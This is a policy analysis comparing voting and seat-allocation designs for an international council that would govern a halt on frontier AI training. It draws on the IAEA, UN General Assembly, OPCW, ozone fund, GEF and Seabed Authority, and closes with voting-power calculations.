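States might claim a reserved seat on a halt council because they develop frontier models, make AI chips or supply chipmaking equipment.

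| Ground for a seat | Likely claimants | Possible measure | Difficulty during a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | United States, China | The most capable models trained before a fixed date | Nobody may train a better one |
| AI chips | United States, South Korea, and Taiwan if it could join | Chips produced under monitoring | The regime may restrict production |
| Chipmaking equipment | Netherlands, Japan, United States | Advanced machines built and still tracked | Few, since the machines also make ordinary chips |

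The IAEA once had separate seats for suppliers. Its first Board reserved two for producers of source materials, chosen from Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal, and one for a supplier of technical assistance. No country could hold the same kind of supplier seat two years in a row. Belgium argued that there would be no agency without the producers, while Burma feared that a few countries would monopolise the Board. An amendment abolished these seats in 1973. Today the Netherlands could make Belgium's argument with more force, because no other country can replace ASML's machines.

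Separate seats for each ground would also avoid the problem that the IAEA's experts could not solve. The council would rank chip producers only against other chip producers, so it would not have to weigh Dutch chipmaking machines against Chinese AI models.

#### Who certifies the claim

Under the IAEA's procedure, the council's current members would choose the next designated members. Iran has called the resulting membership "self-perpetuating". The bigger problem for leading states is that a majority could remove them. On a council with the IAEA's proportions, the elected members alone could vote to designate another state in a leading state's place, much as the Board replaced South Africa with Egypt. The United States and China would not sign a treaty that allowed this.

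The treaty could instead name the United States and China as holders of the two developer seats and fill the other reserved seats from a published ranking. The technical staff would compile the ranking each year from the measures in the treaty, and it would apply unless two-thirds of the council rejected it. Staff could still skew the figures, so members would need access to the data to check them. Drafters would also have to decide what happens if a third state reaches the frontier before the halt begins. Adding a seat, as the IAEA did for China in 1984, is easier to agree on than taking one away.

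#### Whether a state that stops keeps its seat

If the treaty reserved seats for states that are currently developing frontier AI, a state would lose its claim to a seat by obeying the halt. A state that trained secretly would have the best claim, but it could not make that claim without revealing its violation.

The IAEA avoids this because it reserves seats for states that are advanced in nuclear technology, whether or not they still use it. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 and was still on the Board for 2025–26, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA wraps annual conference with key nuclear resolutions*. It still had nuclear engineers and a nuclear industry after the closures.

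An AI council could follow the same principle by judging developers on what they had achieved by a fixed date. But after a twenty-year halt, a state's models from 2026 would be a poor guide to what it could do if development restarted, and its remaining chips and trained researchers would matter more. The treaty could therefore require a review of the developer seats every ten years, with credit for chips that inspectors had confirmed destroyed, so that a state would not lose its seat by disarming.

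Cheating should affect a member's vote more than its seat. If the council found that a designated member had trained an illegal model, it could suspend that member's vote until inspectors confirmed the training had stopped. The state would still attend, hear the evidence and answer questions, which is the main reason for giving it a permanent place.

Leading states would still have little formal protection on a council with the proportions of the IAEA's Board. The United States and China would have two of 35 votes and would need ten allies to block a decision that required a two-thirds majority. But the designated members together would have 13 votes, just over a third. Belgium observed in 1985 that no reform of the Board could succeed unless it preserved such a "blocking third". If training limits needed a two-thirds majority and inspections only a simple majority, the designated members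 could together block a limit they opposed, but they would need five elected members' votes to block an inspection.

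## Giving every state one vote: the UN model

Each of the UN General Assembly's 193 members has one vote, with no weighting and no reserved seats, so the United States and China together hold about 1% of the total. In a halt assembly built this way, Malawi's vote would count as much as either leading state's, and Malawi would never have to wait for a seat.

### The Assembly's rules

Under the United Nations' *Rules of Procedure*, "important questions" need two-thirds of the members present and voting. These include recommendations on peace and security, the budget, the admission and expulsion of members, and the election of the Security Council's non-permanent members. Other questions need a simple majority.

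"Present and voting" means voting yes or no, so an abstention lowers the number of yes votes a proposal needs. If all 193 members vote, a two-thirds majority is 129, and 65 members can block a proposal but not pass one. But the Assembly can decide with only 97 members present, and if exactly 97 attend and all of them vote, 65 are enough to pass a proposal.

Most of the General Assembly's decisions are not binding. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can discuss and recommend, but it must refer any security question that requires action to the Security Council. Its binding powers are mostly internal. It approves the budget, divides the cost among members and elects members of other UN bodies.

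This weakness may explain why powerful states accepted equal votes. *The General Assembly*, a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on UN reform, argues that the great powers of 1945 expected the Assembly mainly to advise, while the Security Council held the real power. The United States also had little to fear at first, because it and its allies made up more than half of the 51 founding members. That majority disappeared as former colonies joined. The United States and the Soviet Union later negotiated their main nuclear arms limits with each other, outside the UN. Leading states could also negotiate the terms of an AI halt among themselves if they thought the assembly had too much power.

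### Equal states, unequal populations

The case for equal votes rests on sovereign equality, the legal principle that no state has authority over another, however large. A halt treaty would require Malawi, like the United States, to admit inspectors. If a few large states could use heavier votes to change Malawi's duties, Malawi would in effect be under their authority.

Equal votes also have the practical advantage that negotiators don't have to agree on what makes a state important. Disagreement over this has held up reform of the IMF's quotas and the IAEA's Board for decades.

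In *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) value the UN as the only forum where every member has an equal seat. But they warn that governments without their own experts can't negotiate confidently with AI companies. Such a government could have a full vote on a training limit without being able to judge whether the limit was sensible.

The main objection is that giving every state one vote gives people in small states far more voting weight than people in large ones. China has about 120,000 times as many people as Nauru, but each has one vote. The table combines the United Nations' 2023 population estimates with the 2025–27 budget shares from the UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024).

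| Members | Share of votes | Share of world population | Share of UN budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 129 least populous | 67% | 8.7% | 12.7% |
| The 129 that pay least | 67% | 22% | 1.7% |
| The 65 least populous | 34% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| United States and China | 1% | 22% | 42% |

States that together have less than a tenth of the world's people could therefore supply a two-thirds majority. The 129 members that pay least together contribute less than Spain, though they have about as many people as the United States and China combined.

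The 129 least populous members include the Netherlands, Switzerland and Singapore but not Malawi, which has more people than any of the three. The 129 members that pay least include Malawi, Bangladesh and Ethiopia but none of those rich states. A coalition of "small states" would have to unite governments with very different interests in AI, so the figures show only what the rule permits, not how likely such a coalition is.

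*The General Assembly* proposes replacing equal votes with votes weighted by the average of a state's share of world population, its share of the world economy and an equal share given to every member. China would have about 12% of the votes, the United States 8.3%, India 7.9% and Liberia 0.2%. According to the chapter, states would probably never let the Assembly make binding rules unless votes roughly matched size. The two leading states, China and the United States, would together hold only about 20% of the votes, too few to block a two-thirds decision without other states.

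WFM Canada (2017), a group that campaigns for world federation, would instead keep equal votes but make some resolutions binding. These would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of states with at least half of the world's people. The 129 least populous members could no longer bind everyone else, but the United States and China couldn't block a resolution by themselves.

### Three votes that powerful states opposed

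Three recent votes show what equal voting can achieve when powerful states object. The last column counts all 193 members of the UN, or of the Chemical Weapons Convention for the 2018 vote.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Support among votes cast | Support among all members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons (2017) | 122 | 1 | 1 | 99% | 63% |
| Let inspectors assign blame for chemical attacks (2018) | 82 | 24 | 26 | 77% | 42% |
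| Appoint the UN's AI panel (2026) | 117 | 2 | 2 | 98% | 61% |

None of the three proposals won 129 votes, so all three would have failed if the rules had required two-thirds of all members. A halt treaty should therefore state whether its thresholds are fractions of all members or of votes cast.

#### The nuclear ban

The General Assembly launched negotiations on a nuclear ban in December 2016, and 122 states adopted the text the following July. No nuclear-armed state took part in the talks or signed the treaty. It bans developing, testing, possessing and using nuclear weapons, but only for the states that join. Supporters avoided the Conference on Disarmament's consensus rule by negotiating through the General Assembly, but they gained no control over any nuclear weapons.

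Supporters of the ban hope it will make nuclear weapons harder to defend morally. That may happen over decades, but a halt treaty has to stop training runs from the start. If a large majority of states adopted a halt treaty without the United States and China, the treaty would bind mostly states that don't train frontier models.

Nuclear-armed states didn't need to buy anything from the 122 states that voted for the nuclear ban. Frontier AI is different because the suppliers of chips and chipmaking machines could slow the leading states by joining a halt and refusing to export to states outside it. But the only vote against the nuclear ban came from the Netherlands, a NATO member and the home of ASML. A large majority of states could easily vote for a halt without the few suppliers that would make it effective.

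#### Blame for chemical attacks

Before the 2018 vote, an earlier team of investigators, set up jointly by the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), had blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. According to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, Russia then used its Security Council veto to block an extension of the team's mandate. Russia had no veto in the OPCW's assembly, where each member has one vote.

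Sanders-Zakre (2018), in *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*, reports that on 29 May Britain and eleven other states requested a special session, and that more than 64 members supported the request. The session opened on 26 June. SIPRI's *Non-proliferation, arms control and disarmament, 2018* gives the vote as 82 to 24, with 26 abstentions, after members had defeated five amendments. The proposal needed two-thirds of the votes cast and passed comfortably, but it would have failed if 18 of the 26 abstaining states had voted against it.

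In *On the Results of the Vote on the British Draft Decision* (2018), Kalamanov, the head of Russia's delegation, declared "categorical disagreement" and accused the decision's supporters of politicising the organisation. The Moscow Times' *Russia Envoy* (2018) reported that Moscow was questioning the OPCW's future. The members still approved money for the new investigators in November, though a review conference the same month ended without an agreed document (Sanders-Zakre, *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference*, 2018). The investigators later blamed Syria's air force for several attacks, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's right to vote.

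Equal votes worked here because the OPCW's staff could carry out the main decision themselves, collecting evidence and publishing a name without Russia's help. The assembly of a halt regime could likewise instruct its inspectors to name whoever had broken a training limit, even if that was the United States. Stopping the training is much harder, because an order to shut down a company's data centre in California or Beijing works only if the American or Chinese government enforces it. The treaty would have to require each government to pass laws for enforcing these orders before any dispute arose.

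#### The AI panel

The Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 to publish yearly assessments of the technology's risks and opportunities. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members for three years. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the United States requested a recorded vote and called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Only Paraguay joined it in voting no, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The Republic, an American newspaper, noted that US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. China asked the panel to focus on helping countries build up their own AI skills and institutions.

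The United States therefore couldn't block the panel, but it lost very little, because the panel can't inspect a laboratory or demand a company's test results. Before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting held in Geneva in July 2026, the panel warned that governments might not get the evidence they needed until it was too late to act. A similar panel in a halt regime would need a treaty right to see inspection data. Otherwise the leading states could still control what it learned, even if they lost the vote on its members.

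A smaller problem with the appointment was that the Assembly voted on all 40 names together, even though Ukraine objected to a Russian nominee who, it said, managed a state-owned bank. If panel members are to judge whether a halt can safely end, the assembly should be able to reject one candidate without rejecting the rest.

The Dialogue cannot make binding rules. In *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that the Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, described agreement among 193 states as "almost impossible". A deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency called binding global rules essentially unachievable in the current political climate. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) finds that international bodies have mostly produced soft law on AI, meaning commitments without legal force.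 States have accepted equal votes in the UN's work on AI partly because those votes have little binding effect.

### Being outvoted and being blocked

Leading states fear that, with equal votes, many small states will outvote them and impose a decision. They also fear that small states will block a decision the halt depends on, perhaps to demand cheaper access to AI in return. Requiring a larger majority to pass decisions reduces the first danger but increases the second.

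The table assumes that all 193 members vote. The population columns show the smallest share of the world's people that a group of states could represent and still be able to pass or block a proposal.

| Threshold | Votes to pass | Fewest people who could pass it | Votes to block | Fewest people who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 97 | 3.4% | 97 | 3.4% |
| Two-thirds | 129 | 8.7% | 65 | 0.9% |
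| Three-quarters | 145 | 14% | 49 | 0.4% |
| 85% | 165 | 24% | 29 | 0.07% |
| Unanimity | 193 | Everyone | 1 | Almost nobody |

Raising the voting threshold from a simple majority to 85% makes it harder to outvote the leaders, but the other 191 members could still pass anything without them. It would also let 29 states with a combined population under six million block any decision.

No reasonable threshold would let the two leading states block a proposal by themselves. Their two votes would be enough only if a proposal needed at least 192 of 193 votes, and then any other two members could block it as well. At a two-thirds threshold they would need 63 allies, and the United States had one in the vote on the AI panel.

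Abstentions reduce the number of votes needed both to pass a decision and to block one. If only 119 members vote yes or no, as on the AI panel, 80 can pass an important question and 40 can block it. A leading state might find it easier to persuade its friends to abstain than to vote against a popular proposal, but under the UN's rule their abstentions lower the number of yes votes the proposal needs. Requiring two-thirds of all members would make every abstention count as a vote against. It would also let 65 members stop a decision by being absent, without having to explain why.

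The UN budget offers some evidence that majorities don't always exploit rich states. The Assembly adopted the current scale of contributions in December 2024 by 157 votes to 5, according to the UN's voting record. The scale caps any member's share at 22%, and only the United States is at the cap. Poorer states had more than enough votes to remove the cap. They presumably kept it because an American refusal to pay would hurt them more than the cap does.

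A halt assembly would depend on the leading states even more, because it would need their permission to enter data centres. That dependence should make extreme demands less likely. It doesn't fully answer Aarne and Petrie's fear of hostile coalitions, though, because a coalition could still vote for a slightly lower training limit, and a leading state might not walk out over that.

### Which decisions suit equal votes

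Equal votes work best for decisions that the organisation can carry out itself and that can wait a few weeks.

The case for giving each state one vote is clearest in electing the council. All members have to live with the council's decisions, and an election doesn't require anyone in California or Beijing to act. The UN holds its elections by secret ballot, whereas on other questions any member can demand a recorded vote. Secrecy would help states that depend on the United States or China vote as they wished. A simple majority, with a run-off between the two leading candidates, would stop 65 members from keeping a seat empty.

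The budget is more difficult. Members that pay very little could outvote the leading states, which would want some protection against large increases. But non-leading states need a way to question how the regime spends its money and whether it inspects all members equally. The assembly could review the accounts and approve any budget increase by a two-thirds vote. If the vote failed, last year's budget would continue, so sixty-five members could block an increase but couldn't leave the inspectors without money.

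Taking votes away from members that fall behind on dues would do little to make the largest contributors pay. A UN member loses its vote in the Assembly once it owes two full years of dues, unless it failed to pay for reasons beyond its control. Ghana, Togo and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had all paid enough by February 2026 to owe less than that. The United States would lose only one vote in 193, so a halt regime would need a penalty that matters more to a leading state, such as suspending its right to request inspections.

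An assembly in which every state has one vote is well suited to reviewing a council's decisions each year. The UN Security Council must send the General Assembly annual reports. A halt council could likewise report to an assembly of its member states, explaining each change to the limits and each inspection it refused. If a majority of the assembly found an explanation inadequate, the council would have to reconsider the decision and publish a reply. That wouldn't force a leading state to change its vote, but it would make a refusal to inspect harder to hide.

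States should also have equal votes on the conditions for lifting the halt, because people everywhere are exposed if superintelligence goes wrong. Members could adopt these conditions by a two-thirds majority when the regime begins, then vote decades later on whether they had been met. If the second vote also required two-thirds, 65 states could block approval to demand concessions. A simple majority would be safer, provided that the scientific panel and the council also had to approve. The assembly could then prevent the two leading states from ending the halt on their own, and a small group of states would have little power to demand concessions for its votes.

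The assembly should not decide urgent changes to the training limits. The OPCW took four weeks to open a special session after one was requested, almost as long as the thirty days that emergency limits last in both MIRI-linked drafts. Most delegations would also lack the experts to compare one limit with another. The assembly could still hear appeals afterwards, as it can under the CTBT.

An assembly that gives every state one vote is even less suited to deciding on inspections. A member accusing the United States would have to show its evidence to nearly two hundred governments, some of them close American allies, and the suspects could move chips while delegates debated. The assembly's only role in inspections should be to decide afterwards whether the accuser acted in bad faith.

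## Balancing two groups: donor-recipient parity and chamber voting

Under equal votes, many small states can outvote the few that pay most of the costs, while weighting votes by financial contribution lets those few outvote the rest. Two environmental funds avoid both outcomes by requiring a double majority, which means a proposal must win in each of two groups or under each of two ways of counting votes.

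### The ozone fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its Multilateral Fund pays developing countries the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. A committee of fourteen runs the fund, with seven members from developing countries and seven from developed ones, according to the UN Environment Programme's page *Executive Committee*. The two groups hold the chair in alternate years.

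The committee must try for consensus first. If that fails, the rules published by UNEP require approval by two-thirds of the members voting, including a majority of each group. If all fourteen vote, a proposal needs ten votes, including at least four from each group.

Four members of one group can therefore block a proposal, compared with five under an ordinary two-thirds rule. The group requirement changes the result only when all seven members of one group and exactly three of the other vote in favour. When the two groups are the same size, most of each group's protection comes from the two-thirds threshold.

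The committee has rarely needed this rule. *Enhancing the Voice of Developing Countries in the World Bank* (Jakobeit, 2004) found that after more than a decade the committee still normally decided by consensus, and that both sides' early worries about the voting structure had largely faded. The Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *75th Meeting of The Executive Committee of The Multilateral Fund* reports that the fund had approved activities worth over $3 billion by that meeting.

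Countries have since stopped making nearly all the ozone-depleting chemicals that the protocol bans. The voting rule can explain only part of this, because manufacturers also found substitutes and the protocol restricts trade in the chemicals with states outside it.

### The Global Environment Facility

The Global Environment Facility (GEF) pays for projects in developing countries on problems such as climate change and the loss of species. It started in 1991 as a three-year trial, run largely by the World Bank. Developing countries then demanded one vote per state, while donors preferred votes in proportion to the money each state contributed (Marcoux, Peeters and Tierney 2011, *Principles or Principals*).

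Under the GEF's 1994 compromise, if consensus fails, a proposal needs the support of 60% of the participating states and of states that have supplied 60% of all contributions. With the 183 members the GEF had in 2017, at least 110 states had to agree, so 74 could block a proposal, as could donors that had together given more than 40% of the money. Contributions count from the start of the fund, so a state that begins paying late needs many years to catch up with the early donors.

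The ozone fund sorts states into two groups for a vote, whereas the GEF counts every state once as a participant and again by what it has paid. The GEF uses the two groups to allocate council seats instead. Its council rules give 18 of the 32 seats to constituencies of recipient countries and 14 to constituencies made up mainly of non-recipients (GEF, 2024). If a constituency can't agree on a new representative, the current one stays.

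The GEF council had never held a vote by 2011, according to Marcoux and colleagues, although it came close in a dispute over how to divide money among recipients. Its procedure discourages voting. Jakobeit reports that under the 1994 rules members had to receive a motion at one meeting before they could vote on it at the next, and the council normally meets twice a year. Even a special meeting requires four weeks' notice. A halt council that copied this procedure would take months to order an inspection.

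The voting rule still has an effect, as Leech argues it does at the IMF. Staff know that either side could defeat a project, so they drop or change proposals before the council sees them.

### What each side gained

The GEF has provided more than $27 billion over three decades, according to its *Countries pledge $3.9 billion to Global Environment Facility towards ambitious ninth replenishment* (2026). *Evaluation of the GEF Partnership and Governance Structure* (2018), by the fund's own evaluation office (GEF IEO), reports that 73% of survey respondents thought the fund was well governed. The evaluators also found a high level of trust and common purpose. But more than half of the respondents worked for the fund's secretariat or for the agencies that carry out its projects, so the 73% figure is weak evidence of how satisfied governments were.

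Donors gained protection from being forced to contribute. They negotiate their contributions every four years outside the council, and GEF's *Instrument for the Establishment of the Restructured Global Environment Facility* lets any participant leave by filing a notice. Donors had pledged about $5.3 billion for the four years to June 2026, and recipients had no vote on the reduction for the next four years. The new pledges started at $3.9 billion and later passed $4.5 billion, according to the GEF.

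Recipients gained the power to reject terms, but they have found it hard to use. Marcoux and colleagues describe how donors attach priorities to their money during the negotiations held every four years, and the council hesitates to reject those priorities for fear of losing the money. In 2002–03 the United States, Britain and France pressed for a system to rate recipients on how well they carried out projects. Germany and the Netherlands sided with the developing countries. Together they could have blocked the plan in the council, but the developing countries gave way.

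Marcoux and colleagues expected the 1994 reform to move money towards projects that developing countries preferred, such as clean water, but they found little change. Their paper is an early draft and does not explain the result. One plausible reason is that donors control the size of the fund, so developing countries' veto over spending is worth less because donors can respond by giving less.

Leading states could use the same tactic in a halt regime. If they supplied medical AI or approved chips voluntarily, they could threaten to supply less whenever other members rejected their conditions. Non-leading states would therefore need both a minimum supply fixed by the treaty and a vote on how to share it.

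### Chambers on the seabed

The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, has a 36-member council and divides most of the members into four chambers according to their interest in the minerals. The table combines Forethought's list of chambers with the voting rule in the 1994 agreement on seabed mining.

| Chamber | Members | Opponents needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| Largest consumers of the minerals | 4 | 3 |
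| Largest investors in seabed mining | 4 | 3 |
| Exporters of the same minerals | 4 | 3 |
| Developing states in the other seats | Up to 24 | 13, if there are 24 |

Most important decisions need two-thirds of the council and fail if a majority of any chamber opposes them, though a tie within a chamber doesn't block them. Three consumer states can therefore stop a proposal that the other 33 members support. The developing states gain much less from their chamber. If they hold all 24 seats, they need 13 opponents to block a proposal through it, which is already enough to defeat a two-thirds vote.

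The chambers were a concession to industrial states, most of which had refused to ratify the Law of the Sea Convention of 1982 because of its mining rules. The 1994 agreement also dropped limits on production and a requirement that mining companies share technology. It guaranteed the United States a council seat if the country joined. The largest contributors received places on a finance committee that decides by consensus, so the council can't easily spend their money against their wishes.

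The chambers have had little to do with the Authority's best-known failure, its long negotiation over rules for commercial mining. Those rules need consensus in the council, so one member can hold them up. In 2021 Nauru, which sponsored a mining company, invoked a clause that gave the council two years to finish. The council missed the deadline and still had no rules in April 2025. By then, more than thirty governments wanted a pause or ban on seabed mining.

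The 1994 agreement has the opposite default for individual mining applications. An application recommended by the Authority's technical commission is approved unless two-thirds of the council, including a majority of every chamber, votes to reject it. Two members of a four-member chamber can therefore prevent a rejection by voting for the application.

A halt council that copied both rules could be unable to agree on a training limit and also unable to stop a training run that its technical staff had recommended approving. Chamber voting may be reasonable for approving an exemption from the halt, since a deadlock leaves the ban in place, but it is dangerous for refusing one, since a deadlock then lets the training run proceed.

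### Why the United States stayed out

Some evidence supports Forethought's suggestion that the lack of weighted voting kept the United States out. In 1982 President Reagan asked for a decision-making role that reflected states' interests and financial contributions, and the United States voted against the convention that year. But he also objected to the production limits, the sharing of technology, and the possibility that other states could amend the mining rules without American consent.

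The explanation is much weaker after 1994. The Clinton administration judged that the new agreement had met the American objections, signed it and sent it to the Senate. George W. Bush also supported joining. The agreement still had no weighted voting, so both administrations were prepared to accept chambers and a guaranteed seat instead.

The US Senate has never held a final vote on the Law of the Sea Convention. Approving a treaty takes two-thirds of the senators voting, and in 2012 opponents announced that they had 34 senators, just enough to block it. Many of them objected to sharing revenue with other countries and to any international authority over American companies. Weighted votes would not have removed those objections. Voting rules seem to have been one of several obstacles in 1982 and a minor one later.

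In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences for mining in international waters under a 1980 American law, bypassing the Authority. Within days, The Metals Company, which had a subsidiary sponsored by Nauru, applied for an American permit. The United States had never joined the Authority, so members' votes in the council could not stop it.

Negotiators of a halt treaty could repeat the mistake made in 1994, when negotiators rewrote the seabed-mining regime to satisfy the United States, which then didn't ratify it. Any special voting rights for the United States or China should take effect only when that state ratifies the treaty. A technology company that disliked the halt would have a strong reason to move to a country outside it, much as The Metals Company turned from Nauru to Washington for permission to mine. Denying AI chips to countries outside the treaty would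 help prevent this, but would do little against one that already had large data centres.

### Who the two groups would be

Both environmental funds distribute money, so their donors and recipients are fairly easy to identify. A halt regime mainly provides restraint. If a donor leaves the GEF, the fund gets smaller, but if a leading state resumes frontier training, every other member loses the protection it joined for.

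Developing countries also had bargaining power over environmental problems because, as Jakobeit explains, nobody could solve those problems without them. The Netherlands and India have this kind of power over a halt, but Malawi has very little. Malawi might gain from sharing a group with India, but only while both countries wanted the same things.

There are at least three ways to draw the line.

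| State | Leaders or others | Giving up frontier training or receiving access to permitted AI | Funders or funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Leader | Giving up | Funder |
| China | Leader | Giving up | Disputed |
| France | Other | Giving up, on a smaller scale | Funder |
| Netherlands | Other | Fits neither well | Funder |
| India | Other | Could claim either | Probably funded |
| Malawi | Other | Receiving | Funded |

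#### Leaders and others

Dividing members into leading states and everyone else is simple, but it gives chip suppliers little influence. In a regime with 191 members, 189 would belong to the second group, and 95 of them could form a majority without the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea. Large middle-income states such as India and Brazil could be outvoted in the same way.

The wording of the rule would also matter a great deal. The ozone fund requires a majority of each group to vote in favour. In a group made up of the United States and China, a majority means both, so each would have a veto, as they do in the November agreement by Scher and colleagues. Under the Seabed Authority's wording, a chamber blocks a proposal only if a majority of its members oppose it. The two leading states would then have to oppose a proposal together, so China could not block an inspection of a Chinese data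 centre by itself.

#### Giving up training and receiving access

Grouping states by what they give up comes closest to the central bargain of a halt. Some members would stop training frontier models, and others would receive AI for medicine or education that they could not build themselves.

But a state has more influence in a smaller group, so governments would compete to join the smaller one, which is for states that give something up. India could argue that it belongs there because it sacrifices its chance to catch up. A fixed test would settle most of these disputes, for example whether a developer in the country had trained a model above 10²⁴ FLOP before a date already in the past. France would probably qualify on this test, and India might.

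The Netherlands would not obviously qualify, even though a halt could cost it much of the market for its most advanced machines. If the test also counted chipmaking capacity placed under monitoring, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would belong to a small group and have far more power than they would in a group of 189. This is the most favourable of the three divisions for suppliers, but it could leave the United States and China outnumbered in their own group, and they would probably object.

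#### Funders and funded

The third division would follow the environmental funds most closely. It would group the suppliers with the United States, because all of them are rich, but China would be hard to place. China counts as a developing country under the Montreal Protocol, although it now pays about a fifth of the UN budget. If it sat with the recipients in a halt regime, the two leading states would be in opposite groups, and each would look for allies to help block the other.

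Dividing states into donors and recipients also has little connection with AI. Switzerland would be a donor because it is wealthy, while India, despite its engineers and data centres, would probably be grouped with Malawi. The division makes sense for sharing the cost of inspections, but for little else.

#### Two counts instead of two groups

A halt treaty could use the GEF's method to avoid sorting states into groups. With 191 members, a proposal would need support from at least 115 states that together pay at least 60% of assessed dues. If dues followed the UN scale, the United States and China would together pay 42%, so they could block a proposal together but not separately. Suppliers and middle-income states would be counted in both totals without having to join a group.

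A leading state with rich allies could still protect itself. The United States, Japan, Germany, Britain and France together pay more than 40% of the UN budget, so they could block an inspection of an American laboratory. China would find it harder to form such a coalition because most of the other large contributors are American allies, so it might reject the rule.

The European Union limits the power of its largest states to block laws. Its member governments pass most laws by a double majority of states and population. Forethought notes that a proposal that falls short on population can still pass unless at least four states oppose it, so the three largest can't block it alone. A halt regime could likewise let large contributors block an inspection only if a minimum number of states, perhaps ten, opposed it.

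### Confining the double majority to benefits and budget

A double majority lets either group block a decision, whereas a single count has only one possible blocker. This is workable for the environmental funds because a delayed project usually does limited harm, so members can wait for a consensus. But a suspected training run may finish within weeks. If an inspection needed a majority in both groups, leading states could refuse it to protect themselves, and the other group could delay it while asking for cheaper AI.

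Supporters of parity can reply that the rule need not cover every decision. Jakobeit proposed a limited version for the World Bank, in which developing and industrial countries, as groups, would each have to approve loans, projects and staffing policy. Budget and strategy would stay under the existing procedures. In a halt regime, parity could govern the distribution of permitted AI, compensation for suppliers, training for national inspectors and budget increases, while inspections and findings of violation would follow another rule.

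If members failed to agree on benefits, the previous year's distribution could continue. Some states would receive less than they hoped, but nobody would gain a chance to train a dangerous model. Parity would also ease the resentment that equal votes might cause among contributors, because a majority of funders would have to approve any new expense.

Keeping decisions about benefits separate from decisions about inspections would be difficult. A government that lost a vote on access to medical AI could retaliate by refusing to support an inspection, and leading states could offer chips to members that voted against inspecting them. The treaty could reduce this vote trading by automatically giving a fixed share of the benefits to every member that admitted inspectors, leaving only the rest for negotiation.

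The Montreal Protocol offers some evidence against confining parity so narrowly. Its members can also tighten the timetable for phasing out chemicals by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing countries and other members. The change binds every member, including those that voted against it. Members have tightened the timetable several times, though by consensus.

Ozone controls were easier to tighten because companies that sold substitutes could profit from a stricter ban. Few AI developers would profit from a lower training limit, so leading states would have more reason to block one. A double majority would be safer for raising a limit than for lowering one. If either group refused, the old limit would remain, so a small group of leading states could not loosen the halt over everyone else's objections. The limit would still have to fall automatically as training became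 more efficient, with neither group able to block the reductions.

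## Calculating who can pass and who can block

Whether a double majority blocks more proposals than an 85% quota depends on the membership, so the designs need to be compared using the same members. Suppose a halt regime has twenty members, two of which are leading states. Four others supply AI chips or chipmaking machines, as the Netherlands does, or have developers just behind the frontier, as France does. The remaining fourteen range from large markets such as India to states with almost no AI industry, such as Malawi.

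If votes follow a quota, each leader has 28 of the 100 votes, each of the four has 6, and the fourteen split the remaining 20 equally, with about 1.43 each. These invented weights give each leader nearly twenty times as many votes as each of the fourteen.

### The power to act

Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, measured how easily a voting body can reach decisions. Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices*, gives the formula:

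Power to act = ω / 2ⁿ

A group of *n* members can divide between yes and no in 2ⁿ ways, and the proposal passes in ω of them. The ratio ω/2ⁿ is therefore the chance that the proposal passes if every member votes by tossing a coin. For the three members with 50, 49 and 1 votes, it is 3/8 at a threshold of 51.

Coleman found that the original rules of the UN Security Council nearly immobilised it, and that enlarging the council made this worse. A resolution at first needed seven of eleven votes, including those of all five permanent members. If every member voted yes or no by coin toss, with no abstentions, a resolution would pass 2.8% of the time. Today a resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, again including all five permanent members, and would pass 2.6% of the time.

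A high score isn't always good, because a body that can easily lower a training limit can often raise it just as easily. A halt regime should make it easy only to lower the limit.

### The 85% quota in full

Twenty members can vote in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) ways. A proposal needs 85 votes to pass and gets at most 72 without one of the leaders, so both must vote for it. Together they supply 56 votes, and the other eighteen members must supply at least 29.

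| How many of the four vote yes | Ways to choose them | Votes still needed | How many of the fourteen must vote yes | Ways to choose those | Winning combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 5 | At least 4 | 15,914 | 15,914 |
| 3 | 4 | 11 | At least 8 | 6,476 | 25,904 |
| 2 | 6 | 17 | At least 12 | 106 | 636 |
| 1 or 0 | 5 | 23 or more | Impossible, as they have only 20 votes | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 42,454. Dividing by 1,048,576 gives 4.0%.

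### All the designs

The same method gives the other figures. The nine-seat board consists of the two leaders, two of the four suppliers and five of the fourteen other members. The double majority requires four of the six leaders and suppliers and eight of the fourteen other members. A tied vote fails.

| Design | Who can pass a proposal alone | Who can block | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota, simple majority | The two leaders | The two leaders, or one leader and all of the four | 48.0% |
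| Quota, 70% | Neither the leaders nor the other eighteen | One leader with one of the four or two of the fourteen | 22.2% |
| Quota, 85% | Neither the leaders nor the other eighteen | One leader, three of the four, or eleven of the fourteen | 4.0% |
| One vote each, simple majority | Any eleven members | Any ten | 41.2% |
| One vote each, two-thirds | Any fourteen members, so the fourteen can | Any seven | 5.8% |
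| Nine-seat board, simple majority | The five seats held by the fourteen | Any five | 50% |
| Nine-seat board, two-thirds | Any six | Any four | 25.4% |
| Double majority | Neither group | Three of the six, or seven of the fourteen | 13.6% |
| Two leaders by consensus | The two leaders | Either leader | 25% |

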